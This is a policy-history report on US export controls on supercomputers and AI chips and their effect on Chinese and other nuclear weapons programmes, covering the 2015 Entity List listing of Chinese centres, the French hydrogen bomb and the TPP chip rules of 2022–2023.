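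The critics had interests of their own. Their centre had published the 1995 study whose methods the committee attacked, and May had spent his career at one of the laboratories the committee accused of poor security. They conceded that the classified version of the report might justify some of the claims they disputed, which is probably the committee's best defence. Johnston and colleagues quote Cox as saying publicly that the committee had "reported only facts", but the chapter's main finding was a judgement.

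China's cabinet, the State Council, published a point-by-point rebuttal on 15 July 1999 and said that China had developed its neutron bomb itself. In February, after the committee's first conclusions became public, Chinese officials had told the American weapons laboratories that joint technical work on verifying the test ban would have to wait. Panofsky considered the test ban treaty the best protection against China using stolen designs.

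## What did the 2015 listing of Chinese supercomputing centres achieve?

In early 2015, Tianhe-2, at the National Supercomputing Center in Guangzhou, was the fastest computer in the world. It had led the TOP500 ranking since June 2013 with a measured speed of about 34 petaflops (34,000 teraflops), and it ran on American chips, as Burt (2015) reported in *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*. On 18 February the US Commerce Department put the machine's builder and its host on the Entity List. The listing set back one planned upgrade but did not keep China from building faster computers, and it may have pushed Chinese laboratories towards their own chips a little sooner.

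### The notice of 18 February

The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List*, named four Chinese institutions: the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. NUDT is the military university that received the Sun server in 1997. It had built two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, with American processors and circuit boards, and the three centres housed them. The Bureau wrote that the two machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities".

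In American export rules, that phrase covers research, design, manufacture and maintenance of nuclear devices as well as testing. Burt described the worry as being about nuclear tests, but the definition would also cover simulating a warhead under a test ban.

After the listing, anyone sending the four institutions an item subject to American export rules needed a licence, however ordinary the item. The requirement also covered goods sent from third countries or transferred within China, and the Bureau allowed no exceptions. Officials would judge each application on its merits. This was milder than the presumption of denial that the Bureau imposed in the same notice on seven people and companies in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, whom it accused of supporting a militant network.

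The Bureau published no evidence for the nuclear finding. It did not say which programs the machines had run, who had run them, or whether the users included the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the weapons developer it had listed in 1997. The legal standard was also fairly low. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments can add an organisation by majority vote if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the organisation is or might become involved in harmful activities. Removing one requires a unanimous vote. The committee may well have had good classified evidence. In the same notice, when explaining its removal of a German company, the Bureau said that such reviews drew on classified and law enforcement information that it could not publish. But outsiders cannot check the finding about Tianhe.

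Chinese accounts stress civilian use. The Changsha centre belongs to Hunan University, and the Guangzhou centre is on the campus of Sun Yat-sen University. The state news agency Xinhua wrote in *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) that China's centres had long served research institutes and companies from around the world, for work such as earthquake simulation and weather forecasting. Most of this is probably true, and it doesn't contradict the American finding, because many users share a large supercomputer. Weapons designers would have needed only a small share of Tianhe-2. One per cent of it was about 90 times as fast as the Livermore machine of 1998, which barely met the Cox committee's minimum for complete three-dimensional models.

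### Why officials acted against the buyers

A speed limit could no longer stop a buyer from importing the parts for a machine like Tianhe-2 and assembling them. The computer contained about 80,000 Intel chips, and its measured speed averaged 0.4 teraflops per chip. Multiplied by the weight of 0.3 for ordinary processors, that is about 0.13 weighted teraflops, roughly a sixth of the limit the United States had set for a whole computer in 2006. The official formula uses peak speed, which is higher, but even the fastest of these chips was below the limit.

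A threshold low enough to stop the chips would also have stopped sales of ordinary servers. In November 2015, 108 of the 109 Chinese computers in the TOP500 used American processor technology, and Burt put Intel's revenue from China at $10 billion a year. Officials listed four buyers instead, which left nearly all of this trade unaffected.

They could also expect the control to work better against a large supercomputer than against a laboratory buying a few graphics cards. Tianhe-2 had 48,000 accelerators, chips that take over the heaviest calculations from the main processors, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). A local dealer can't easily supply that many without the manufacturer noticing.

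According to Burt, the Commerce Department told Intel in 2014, the year before the listing, that further sales for the two Tianhe machines would need a licence, under a power it had held since the proliferation rules of 1990. Intel applied and the government refused. The Chinese researchers had been counting on Intel's new chips to take Tianhe-2 past 110 petaflops. The instruction applied only to Intel, but the Entity List covered every supplier, including Nvidia, which made the graphics processors in Tianhe-1A.

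The listing applied only to future deliveries. The chips already in Guangzhou and Tianjin kept working, so the machines could continue any weapons calculations they were running. Tianhe-2 remained the world's fastest computer for another 16 months.

### The machines China built next

The table shows each machine's measured speed on Linpack, the test that decides the TOP500 ranking.

| Machine | Location | Date | Speed in petaflops | Main chips |
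|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | Guangzhou | June 2013 | 34 | American |
| Sunway TaihuLight | Wuxi | June 2016 | 93 | Chinese |
| Tianhe-2A | Guangzhou | June 2018 | 61 | American processors, Chinese accelerators |
| OceanLight | Qingdao | March 2021 | about 1,220 | Chinese |
| Tianhe-3, first version | Guangzhou | October 2021 | about 1,300 | Chinese |
| LineShine | Shenzhen | June 2026 | 2,198 | Chinese |

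Sunway TaihuLight was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2 and used no American processors. It did less well on HPCG, a test that requires a computer to move a lot of data for each calculation, as many physics simulations do. It reached 0.371 petaflops on that test, or 0.3 per cent of its theoretical peak (Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*). A weapons laboratory would therefore probably have gained less from TaihuLight than the machine's ranking suggested.

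The listing did its most visible damage to Tianhe-2. NUDT replaced the Intel accelerators with a chip of its own, the Matrix-2000, and kept the Intel server processors it already had. The rebuilt machine, Tianhe-2A, entered the ranking at 61 petaflops in June 2018, more than three years after the notice. (The 110 petaflops planned with Intel's chips was probably a theoretical peak, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

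China then passed one exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops, before the United States did. *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) reports that OceanLight was said to be running by March 2021 and that a first version of Tianhe-3 followed in October. Frontier, the first American exascale machine, went into production in May 2022. China let American experts learn about its two machines but did not enter them in the TOP500, which relies on voluntary submissions.

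The ranking has therefore become a poor guide to Chinese computing. China had 206 systems on it in 2018 and 18 in November 2026, when the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Outside estimates of the unlisted machines also disagree. Prickett Morgan gives the finished Tianhe-3 a peak of about 2.05 exaflops, while *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a paper by researchers who simulated reactor-vessel steel on it, gives 1.6. American officials could work out a Chinese machine's speed from the chip order when Intel was the supplier, but they now know less about the computers that worry them most.

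In June 2026 China returned to the top of the public list with LineShine, and kept first place in November. El Capitan, the Livermore laboratory's machine, was second at 1,809 petaflops. LineShine also came first on HPCG, with 22 petaflops, about 60 times TaihuLight's score, so it does not share that earlier Chinese design's weakness. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes another Chinese exascale computer, with 5,632 nodes of eight accelerators each.

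LineShine's makers had been on the Entity List for years. The United States listed the Shenzhen centre in 2021, along with "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center", Xinhua's name for the machine's builder. The chief designer, Lu Yutong, is a professor at Sun Yat-sen University, according to the university's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026).

### Did the listing speed up Chinese chips?

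Xinhua's commentary of June 2026 called the sanctions a "catalyst for innovation" and credited them with most of China's return to the top. A state news agency has an obvious reason to argue this, since it might discourage further sanctions. The argument could still be right, but it is hard to reconcile with the dates for TaihuLight.

Designing a processor and building a supercomputer around it takes years. Dongarra dates the start of work on LineShine's hardware to 2023, three years before the machine was ranked. TaihuLight appeared only 16 months after the notice, so its designers had almost certainly begun before it. They could also build on earlier Sunway processors, which a machine in Jinan had used to reach 796 teraflops in 2011. The 2015 notice did not name the Wuxi centre, so the listing did not stop it from buying Intel chips. Burt reported in April 2015 that China's political and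 industrial leaders were already pushing for home-grown chips.

Tianhe-2A is better evidence for Xinhua's view, because NUDT wanted Intel's chips and used its own only after losing access to them. But NUDT had a working replacement in about three years, which suggests that it had started on an accelerator before the notice or soon after Intel's refusal. The listing probably influenced which chip went into Tianhe-2 more than whether China would develop its own.

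The 2015 listing may also have helped Chinese chip designers over time. Once American supplies became unreliable, the designers could count on government laboratories as customers even if their products were worse. This is plausible, but nobody can separate the effect of the 2015 listing from that of the 2019 and 2021 listings and the broader American rules of October 2022, which were all in place by the time work on LineShine began.

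Prickett Morgan notes that OceanLight and Tianhe-3, which were built without American chips, used older manufacturing processes, ran hot, took up a lot of space and presumably cost a great deal. He adds that China could easily afford the machines and was determined to build them. A commercial buyer might have given up at that price.

### The listings of 2019 and 2021

The Bureau of Industry and Security later listed the companies that designed China's chips. *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List* (2019), a client note from the law firm Winston & Strawn, describes the additions of 21 June 2019: the supercomputer maker Sugon, three chip companies connected with it, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. The Bureau said that Sugon, the Jiangnan institute and NUDT were leading China's development of exascale computers. It also added four aliases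 that NUDT had used since 2015. A buyer control has to be updated for such name changes, or a seller who checks the list will not find the buyer on it.

The second round took effect on 8 April 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) named four more supercomputing centres, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip designers: Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center. In both rounds the Bureau replaced case-by-case review with a presumption of denial.

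The Bureau's stated reasons became broader each time. In 2015 it named two machines and a nuclear purpose. In 2019 it cited exascale computing in general, which has many military uses besides nuclear weapons. In 2021 it said the seven organisations supported China's military, its military modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. With that wording, the Bureau didn't have to say that any particular centre did nuclear work. The 2019 reasoning also gave Chinese centres a motive to keep quiet about exascale machines, since a record speed could now help put a machine's owner on the list.

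Chip designers were worth listing because most of them rely on other companies to make their chips. Phytium, for example, designed its processors in China but had them made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC reportedly stopped taking new orders from Phytium soon after the 2021 listing.

American officials had found that a buyer is much harder to disguise when ordering custom chips from a factory. Intel's server chips are standard products sold through dealers, so a front company can buy them. A custom processor comes only from a manufacturer that has the design and has prepared its equipment for it, and the manufacturer knows whose design it is. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on American machines and software. That gives the United States some legal power over them, because its export rules cover certain goods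 made abroad with American technology. In 2021 those rules covered only some of what a Taiwanese factory might make for a listed designer. New rules in October 2022 covered more.

LineShine shows how much this control can do against a project with strong state support. Nobody has confirmed who makes its processor. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* rules out TSMC and treats the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, with its 7-nanometre process, as the obvious candidate. TSMC introduced chips of that generation in 2018. If that is right, China built the fastest computer on the public list with manufacturing technology about eight years behind the best.

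It could do so partly because a supercomputer needs few chips. By Dongarra's count, LineShine has 22,680 nodes with two processors each, about 45,000 in all. A factory can supply that many even if a large share of its output is faulty. Prickett Morgan also thinks each chip very likely has spare cores, so a chip with some defects is still usable. Xinhua calls the system fully domestic, although its processor cores follow a design standard from Arm, a British company.

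Listed centres can still buy small amounts of hardware from local dealers. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a June 2026 procurement record in which the Jinan centre awarded a contract for Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers. The contract was worth about $22,000, enough for a handful of devices. Nvidia sells the DGX Spark openly in China, but a listed buyer would still need a licence. The listing therefore failed to keep ordinary hardware out of the centre, though purchases this small would not be enough to build a supercomputer.

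### Remote use of American computers

The Entity List restricts what companies may send to NUDT, but a researcher abroad can log in to a machine in the United States and run a calculation on it.

In a letter of 15 January 2026, John Moolenaar, chair of the House select committee on China, told the National Science Foundation (NSF) that this might be happening on computers it paid for. The NSF funds ACCESS, a programme that gives academic researchers free time on supercomputers across the country. The House Select Committee on China (2026) had searched public records of approved ACCESS accounts and found NUDT listed, along with seven Chinese universities known for their ties to the defence industry. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing* (2026) first reported the letter.

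The gap arose because researchers had to be based in the United States to use the programme but could add colleagues abroad, according to *China May Have Accessed U.S. Supercomputing Resources To Fuel Its Military Modernization* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. FDD reports that Nextgov/FCW confirmed the committee's findings and that dozens of institutions appeared to have access.

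No public evidence supports FDD's suggestion that the United States might have paid for Chinese nuclear weapons research. The committee found accounts, which do not show whether their holders ever ran a program or what it calculated. FDD itself called the extent of the access unclear. A weapons designer would also have good reason to avoid a machine funded by the American government, because its administrators could look at the code. A more likely use is work on materials or fluid flow, which can be published and still be useful to a military university.

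The NSF found users who should not have had access and had closed their accounts by May, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing* (2026). In July it announced that it would ban researchers from spending its money on work with any institution on the government's restricted lists, or with that institution's employees. It had previously decided such cases individually (Quaggin, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, 2026). The ban is due to start in fiscal year 2027 (Hsiao, *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*, 2026). The NSF thus planned to close this route about 12 years after the Commerce Department listed NUDT.

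## Did denying computers slow any nuclear weapons programme?

No public evidence clearly shows that the United States delayed any country's nuclear weapons, or made them worse, by refusing to sell it a computer. In the best-documented case, the American secretary of state thought in 1976 that refusing France a supercomputer might slow its weapons work a little. The Soviet Union had a serious and lasting shortage of fast computers but still built one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

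### What would count as evidence

Johnston credits the early American controls with restricting access to computers, but an effect on weapons is harder to show. It takes evidence that the designers were short of computing, that a supplier refused them a machine that would have helped, and that their weapon then came later or performed worse than it otherwise would have. The last point requires a comparison, such as with a schedule from before the refusal, because weapons programmes also run late for lack of money, materials or political support.

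In late 1964, when the United States was deciding whether to allow two computer sales to France, Rusk asked in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* whether the "inhibiting effect on the French program" was great enough to justify blocking them. He also asked whether the sales would mark the United States as a major supplier of the French weapons programme. A refusal could prevent that embarrassment even if it did not slow the programme. In the same letter, Rusk recommended letting France have 63 kilograms of uranium, because a refusal would cause France only minor technical inconvenience and would look like breaking an agreement. He made no recommendation on the computers.

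Denying a country computers can have effects other than delaying its weapons. A laboratory may finish a weapon on time but trust it less, or its government may start paying for computers of its own. Governments keep weapons schedules secret, so a lack of evidence for delay is only weak evidence that there was none. France is the most useful case because one of its weapons designers has published his account and the United States has declassified some of its deliberations.

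### France and the hydrogen bomb

France exploded its first nuclear device in February 1960. The United States did not want to help it build a strategic force that was not committed to NATO, and in April 1964 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* ordered controls to keep American equipment and technology from contributing to one. The same year Control Data, an American manufacturer, announced its 6000 series of supercomputers, which interested the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA). *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013) says Washington refused an export licence in May 1965, though some accounts put it a year later. The two governments compromised in October 1966. The CEA's civilian side could buy American supercomputers, and it received a CDC 6600 a year later, but the embargo on the military division remained.

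On 24 August 1968 the military division tested France's first hydrogen bomb, a weapon that uses nuclear fusion and can be far more powerful than a fission bomb. The test came eight and a half years after France's first nuclear test, a longer gap than for any of the other four early nuclear powers. The man who had run the design laboratory attributed the delay to something other than the missing computer.

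Billaud and Journé (2008), in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, attribute France's delay to low priority and the lack of a workable idea. Pierre Billaud, who directed the laboratory at Limeil, near Paris, from 1962 to 1966, recalls that the defence ministry repeatedly refused to fund hydrogen bomb research because it wanted simpler warheads for its planned aircraft and missiles. President de Gaulle confirmed this choice for the submarine force in May 1963. The military division's own history (CEA/DAM, 2025) dates the hydrogen bomb's official priority to January 1966. French submarines carried less powerful warheads until 1976, but the government had chosen them two years before the earliest date for the American refusal.

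Computing time was scarce enough at Limeil to cause a quarrel. In June 1965 the head of the fusion branch asked for all of it to develop a new code, which he considered the only sure way to solve the problem. Billaud refused because other projects needed the machines and he thought the designers were missing an idea that they would not get from any code. He eventually removed the branch head from his post. The American refusal may be connected to the quarrel if it came in May 1965, a month earlier, but it cannot have caused the quarrel if it came in 1966.

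Limeil already had powerful American computers, including an IBM Stretch, and two nuclear tests in 1966 had confirmed that the laboratory's codes were sound. In early 1967 its scientists noticed an unexpected effect in their calculations, and in April one of them, Michel Carayol, turned it into a workable design. So simulation mattered a great deal to the French hydrogen bomb, but the designers found their solution without the refused machine.

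Billaud isn't a neutral witness. He had overruled the colleague who wanted more computing, and he lost his post in 1966 when the government grew impatient for results. But CEA/DAM also attributes the solution to physics and laboratory work.

The refusal might have delayed France by about a year, but only if a faster computer had led to Carayol's idea almost as soon as it was running. The CEA's civilian side received its computer a year after the compromise. At that pace, a licence granted in May 1965 would have brought a CDC 6600 to Limeil around May 1966, eleven months before Carayol's idea. A licence granted in May 1966 would have brought one just after it. The laboratory then neglected the idea until a meeting in September 1967, which put it on the test schedule for the following summer.

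The schedule gives no sign of even that much delay. In July 1962 the responsible minister, Gaston Palewski, mentioned 1970 as a possible date for a thermonuclear test. In January 1966 de Gaulle demanded one by 1968, and France met that deadline, two years ahead of Palewski's date. But Palewski's estimate is a weak guide to how fast the work could have gone, because he gave it before the hydrogen bomb had priority.

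### France asks again

After 1966 the United States gradually loosened its conditions for selling computers to France. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger (1971) announced that France would have to give special assurances only for computers with an internal data rate above 200 million bits per second. But the ban on advanced computers for weapons design remained. When IBM asked in 1974 about selling a machine for French weapons work, the government advised it to drop the matter.

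The same year, Kissinger told the French that Washington would sympathetically consider a request for a CDC 7600, Control Data's newer supercomputer. According to Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, the French ordered the machine, and Control Data applied for a licence in July 1975. Officials in three agencies resisted because the written policy still prohibited the sale. IBM also protested, since officials had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt proposed asking President Ford to let the French buy one large computer from whichever American company they preferred, but Kissinger rejected the proposal. In November, a French official was still asking about the request, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975).

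By May 1976 Kissinger had come to favour approving the sale. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he argued that France's programme was so advanced that a refusal would not stop the country from developing its nuclear forces, "though it may slow that process somewhat". Without the new machine, the French might have to combine several less advanced American computers they already owned.

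This is the most direct official statement that a refusal could slow an existing weapons programme. Kissinger was arguing for the sale and had reason to play down its military value, which makes his concession more credible. But his statement was a vague forecast. The State Department's *France, 1973–1976* notes that Ford did not indicate his preference on the memorandum.

The French had by then waited about two years for their computer, but there is no sign that the wait delayed their warheads. According to CEA/DAM, the first French thermonuclear warhead entered service in 1976, a lighter version followed in 1980, and missiles carrying several warheads arrived in 1985. Those dates would show a delay only if the original plans had set earlier ones.

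Kissinger feared that refusing the computer might reverse France's move from atmospheric to underground tests and discourage military cooperation. He also hoped that approval would make France more willing to restrict exports of reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. France, which already had nuclear weapons, was then preparing to sell such a plant to Pakistan, which had none. Approving the computer might therefore have helped to keep plutonium from Pakistan. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt doubted that one computer would give Washington enough leverage to change French policy on nuclear exports.

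### The Soviet Union and Russia

There is clear evidence that the Soviet Union was short of computing power and that the United States refused to sell it some computers, but no clear evidence that this delayed its nuclear weapons programme. A decision from the 1970s, published by the State Department, raised the processing-rate limit for sales to Communist countries under a simplified procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. Officials would review sales of faster machines individually and allow them only for demonstrably peaceful uses.

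Soviet industry could not make up the difference. Goodman and colleagues report that it never reliably mass-produced chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while American manufacturers were putting over a million on one chip. Soviet designers tried to compensate by running many slow processors in parallel. Their computers also lacked good data storage, and few users could access them remotely.

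Despite its shortage of computing power, the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, four years after its first atomic bomb, and built a huge arsenal with the help of hundreds of nuclear tests. Working around slow hardware probably took mathematicians' time away from other problems, and more computing might have made some tests unnecessary. But neither effect proves that any weapon was late.

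Western export controls were only part of the reason for the Soviet computer shortage. Goodman and colleagues also blame cumbersome Soviet political and economic structures, poor chip technology, and security policies on both sides that kept the Soviet computer industry isolated. Even without an embargo, Soviet laboratories might have had slower computers than American laboratories.

After the Cold War, the United States refused some Russian requests for computers that were not especially fast. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*, the IBM computer intended for the Arzamas-16 laboratory was rated at 780 MTOPS. Two of the Pentium II chips used in personal computers in 1998 came close to that. The 1996 refusal withheld a speed that was common two years later, and the laboratory soon got other IBM computers anyway. Russia also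 had less to gain from extra computing than China, so any effect on its weapons would be especially hard to detect.

### India and Pakistan

The United States restricted supercomputer sales to India in the 1980s, but there is little evidence that this affected India's nuclear weapons. India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, before the first Cray supercomputers were on the market, and did not test again until May 1998. The 24-year gap was mainly a political choice, so it is very weak evidence of how fast India's weapons designers could have worked.

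Meanwhile, India developed its own line of supercomputers, called PARAM. An early model used transputers, British microprocessors that were easy to connect in large numbers. According to Goodman and colleagues, the transputers' maker had produced more than a million, and the main distributor had offices in India. Later PARAMs used American microprocessors. According to GAO, the American estimate of their speed, about 2,000 MTOPS, was uncertain because India had not let US officials test one.

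A computer that fast could have helped Indian weapons designers, but its existence doesn't show that they used it or had been waiting for it. Showing that American refusals slowed them would require evidence of calculations they wanted to do but could not.

Pakistan tested nuclear devices later in the same month. GAO described home-built supercomputers in three Tier 3 countries (China, India and Russia), but not in Pakistan. But personal computers are enough for a simple first bomb, so refusing Pakistan a supercomputer would probably have done little to stop it from building such a bomb, though it might have affected later designs.

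### China

China developed its hydrogen bomb faster than any other country, even though Western governments were restricting exports to the whole Communist bloc. Billaud and Journé date its first nuclear test to October 1964 and its first thermonuclear test, China's sixth nuclear test, to June 1967. France had American computers and took about three times as long. Five countries are too few to establish a firm rule, and China had benefited from Soviet help in the 1950s. But the comparison supports Billaud's view that priority mattered more than computing, because China had put great effort into a hydrogen bomb from the start.

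The argument that computing held China back is stronger for the period after its last acknowledged test in 1996. China had carried out about 45 tests, far fewer than the United States or the Soviet Union, and the Energy Department thought it had the most to gain from faster computers. But this judgement about potential benefits doesn't show that China postponed or abandoned a warhead because it lacked them.

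China's arsenal has grown quickly since about 2020, but a country with enough plutonium, factories and missiles can build more warheads of a design it has already tested. So neither the growth nor the smaller arsenal before it proves that China was ever short of computing power. By 2021 China also had its own exascale computers.

| Programme | American restriction | Evidence of a computing shortage | Evidence of a delay or a weaker weapon |
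|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1960s | No supercomputer for the military division | A quarrel over computer time in 1965 | None, and at most about a year on the dates |
| France, 1970s | CDC 7600 held up for about two years | French designers wanted a faster machine | Kissinger's forecast of a slight slowdown |
| Soviet Union | Tight limits on all fast computers | Strong | None, though extra costs are likely |
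| India | Restrictions on supercomputers in the 1980s | None specific to weapons | None |
| Pakistan | Tier 3 limits in the 1990s | None | None |
| China | Communist-bloc embargo, then Tier 3 limits | Possible after testing ended | None |

### Confidence without tests

The French record is a poor guide to how a lack of computing affects confidence in nuclear weapons, because the lack should do more damage to a laboratory that can no longer test. France went on testing until 1996, and CEA/DAM describes simulation as the ultimate means of guaranteeing French weapons since then. But by 1996 France could buy American computers of any speed without a licence, so the restrictions had ended by the time French designers came to depend most on computing.

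Russia and China still faced restrictions when they stopped testing, but outsiders have little way of knowing how much their designers trust a calculation. A laboratory with doubts might keep an older warhead in service, choose a heavier design with more margin for error, or press its government to resume testing. Each of those decisions could have other causes, such as a tight budget or a political dispute. The controls may have reduced designers' confidence, and this remains their most plausible benefit, but the cases offer no good way to measure it.

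### Building computers at home

The French government launched a national computer programme, the Plan Calcul, in 1966, partly because of the American refusal and partly because it worried about American dominance of the computer industry. *Plan Calcul* (2022) places the programme within de Gaulle's Cold War foreign policy and explains that the state wanted an industrial venture but ended up as its financier, entrepreneur and customer.

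The programme did not replace the computers the United States had withheld. According to Mounier-Kuhn, it aimed at medium-sized business machines, and its plans for a large computer remained very vague. France kept buying American computers. By 1969 it had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country except the United States, and Control Data had supplied 32 machines to French customers. Five years later the weapons division was again trying to buy from Control Data.

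India got further with PARAM because it could import the processors. China's early supercomputers also used American technology. In both countries, the refusal to sell complete machines encouraged local engineers to build their own, and they could import the chips, which were the hardest part to make. The Soviet Union had many engineers and designs, but it depended on its own weak chip industry. In 1998 observers told GAO that Russia was still three to ten years behind the West in developing computers.

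## How did supercomputer controls become controls on AI chips?

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to limit the speed of individual chips as well as whole computers, measuring chip speed in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. BIS cited nuclear weapons as one of its reasons. Officials have since revised the rules several times, mostly to keep China from training advanced AI models. The chip limit does little to deny weapons simulation, because a single gaming graphics card now exceeds the million MTOPS that the Cox committee considered necessary for complete three-dimensional models.

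### The rule of October 2022

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) opens with the nuclear argument. On its first pages, officials wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve its calculations in weapons design and testing, including for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. In a later passage on chip factories, they mentioned the computing "necessary to model nuclear explosions". They also gave reasons unrelated to weapons simulation, such as military planning, electronic warfare and the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

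Limits on complete computers had not stopped China from building Tianhe-2 out of imported chips, and a limit on 64-bit performance low enough to block those chips would also have restricted ordinary servers. BIS avoided this problem by counting operations on shorter numbers, which AI chips perform many times faster than server processors do.

The exporter multiplied a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation:

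rating = bits per operation × trillions of operations per second

A chip needed a licence for China if it had a rating of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. In BIS's example, either 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers gives a rating of 4,800. If a chip had different ratings at different bit lengths, the highest one counted. As under the old CTP formula, the exporter had to use the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

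BIS evidently set the threshold just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a rating of 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

The A100's top speed on 64-bit numbers is 19.5 teraflops, a sixteenth of its 16-bit speed. If the rule counted only 64-bit arithmetic, the chip's rating would be 1,248, far below the limit. So the A100 needed a licence because of its AI performance, although BIS had cited nuclear simulation as one reason for the rule.

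BIS dealt with simulation more directly in a separate end-use control. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). That space would fit 400 racks, each four feet square and six and a half feet high. The volume limit is presumably meant to separate closely connected machines from computers scattered over a large site.

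Anyone who knew that certain chips, computers or parts would go into such a machine in China needed a licence, even for repairs. The rule applied whoever owned the machine and whatever it calculated, and officials would normally refuse the licence. BIS counted the system's collective speed, so buyers could no longer stay under the limit by linking many small computers into a cluster, as they had in the 1990s. BIS expected the new end-use controls, which also covered chip factories, to bring in only five extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the chips and the computers containing them.

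The rule also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres, the National University of Defense Technology, chip designers such as Phytium, and AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii. For these buyers, BIS extended its licence requirement to many more goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. It explained that ordinary export controls would not stop the many supercomputer parts made outside the United States. The United States had dealt with this problem in the 1980s by negotiating with Japan, but in 2022 it claimed legal authority over the foreign factories and imposed the chip limits without waiting for its allies to adopt them.

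Unlike the 1990s rules, the new controls also gave civilian buyers in China no higher speed limit than military ones. BIS wrote that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, made it harder to tell which goods were meant for restricted uses. The Wisconsin Project had reported much the same objection in 1995.

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

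Because a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, Nvidia could comply by bringing a chip under just one of them. It began selling Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had slower links, at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100.

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the rule dropped the limit on link speed and added one on "performance density", to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. National Law Review explains that a chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance limit or the new density limit.

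BIS also renamed the performance rating Total Processing Performance (TPP). The regulations calculate it as

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula counts it as two operations. For a chip like the A100, this gives the same result as the 2022 formula. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern transistor designs.

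| Class of chip | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Most powerful | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Less powerful | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and therefore a density of about 6.04. If a manufacturer cut the design in half and sold the halves as separate chips, each would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800. Its density would still be 6.04, however, so it would need a licence. A quarter of an A100 would have a TPP of 1,248 and would not need a licence, but the buyer would need four times as many chips and would lose speed connecting them.

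Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. Both are just under the limits for the less powerful class, 2,400 and 3.2. Nvidia had to give up much more than it had with the A800, which lost only link speed. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP.

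The 2023 rule exempted many gaming chips because the density limits applied only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. For some other chips, BIS created a licence exception that required exporters to give notice of a sale and wait up to 25 days for an answer. This exception resembles the 1997 law on advance notice.

BIS also extended the chip controls to several dozen more countries, mainly to stop diversion to China. Officials would presume approval of license applications for most of these countries and denial for Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. They would also presume denial when a company based in an embargoed country, or with its ultimate parent there, bought chips for an office elsewhere.

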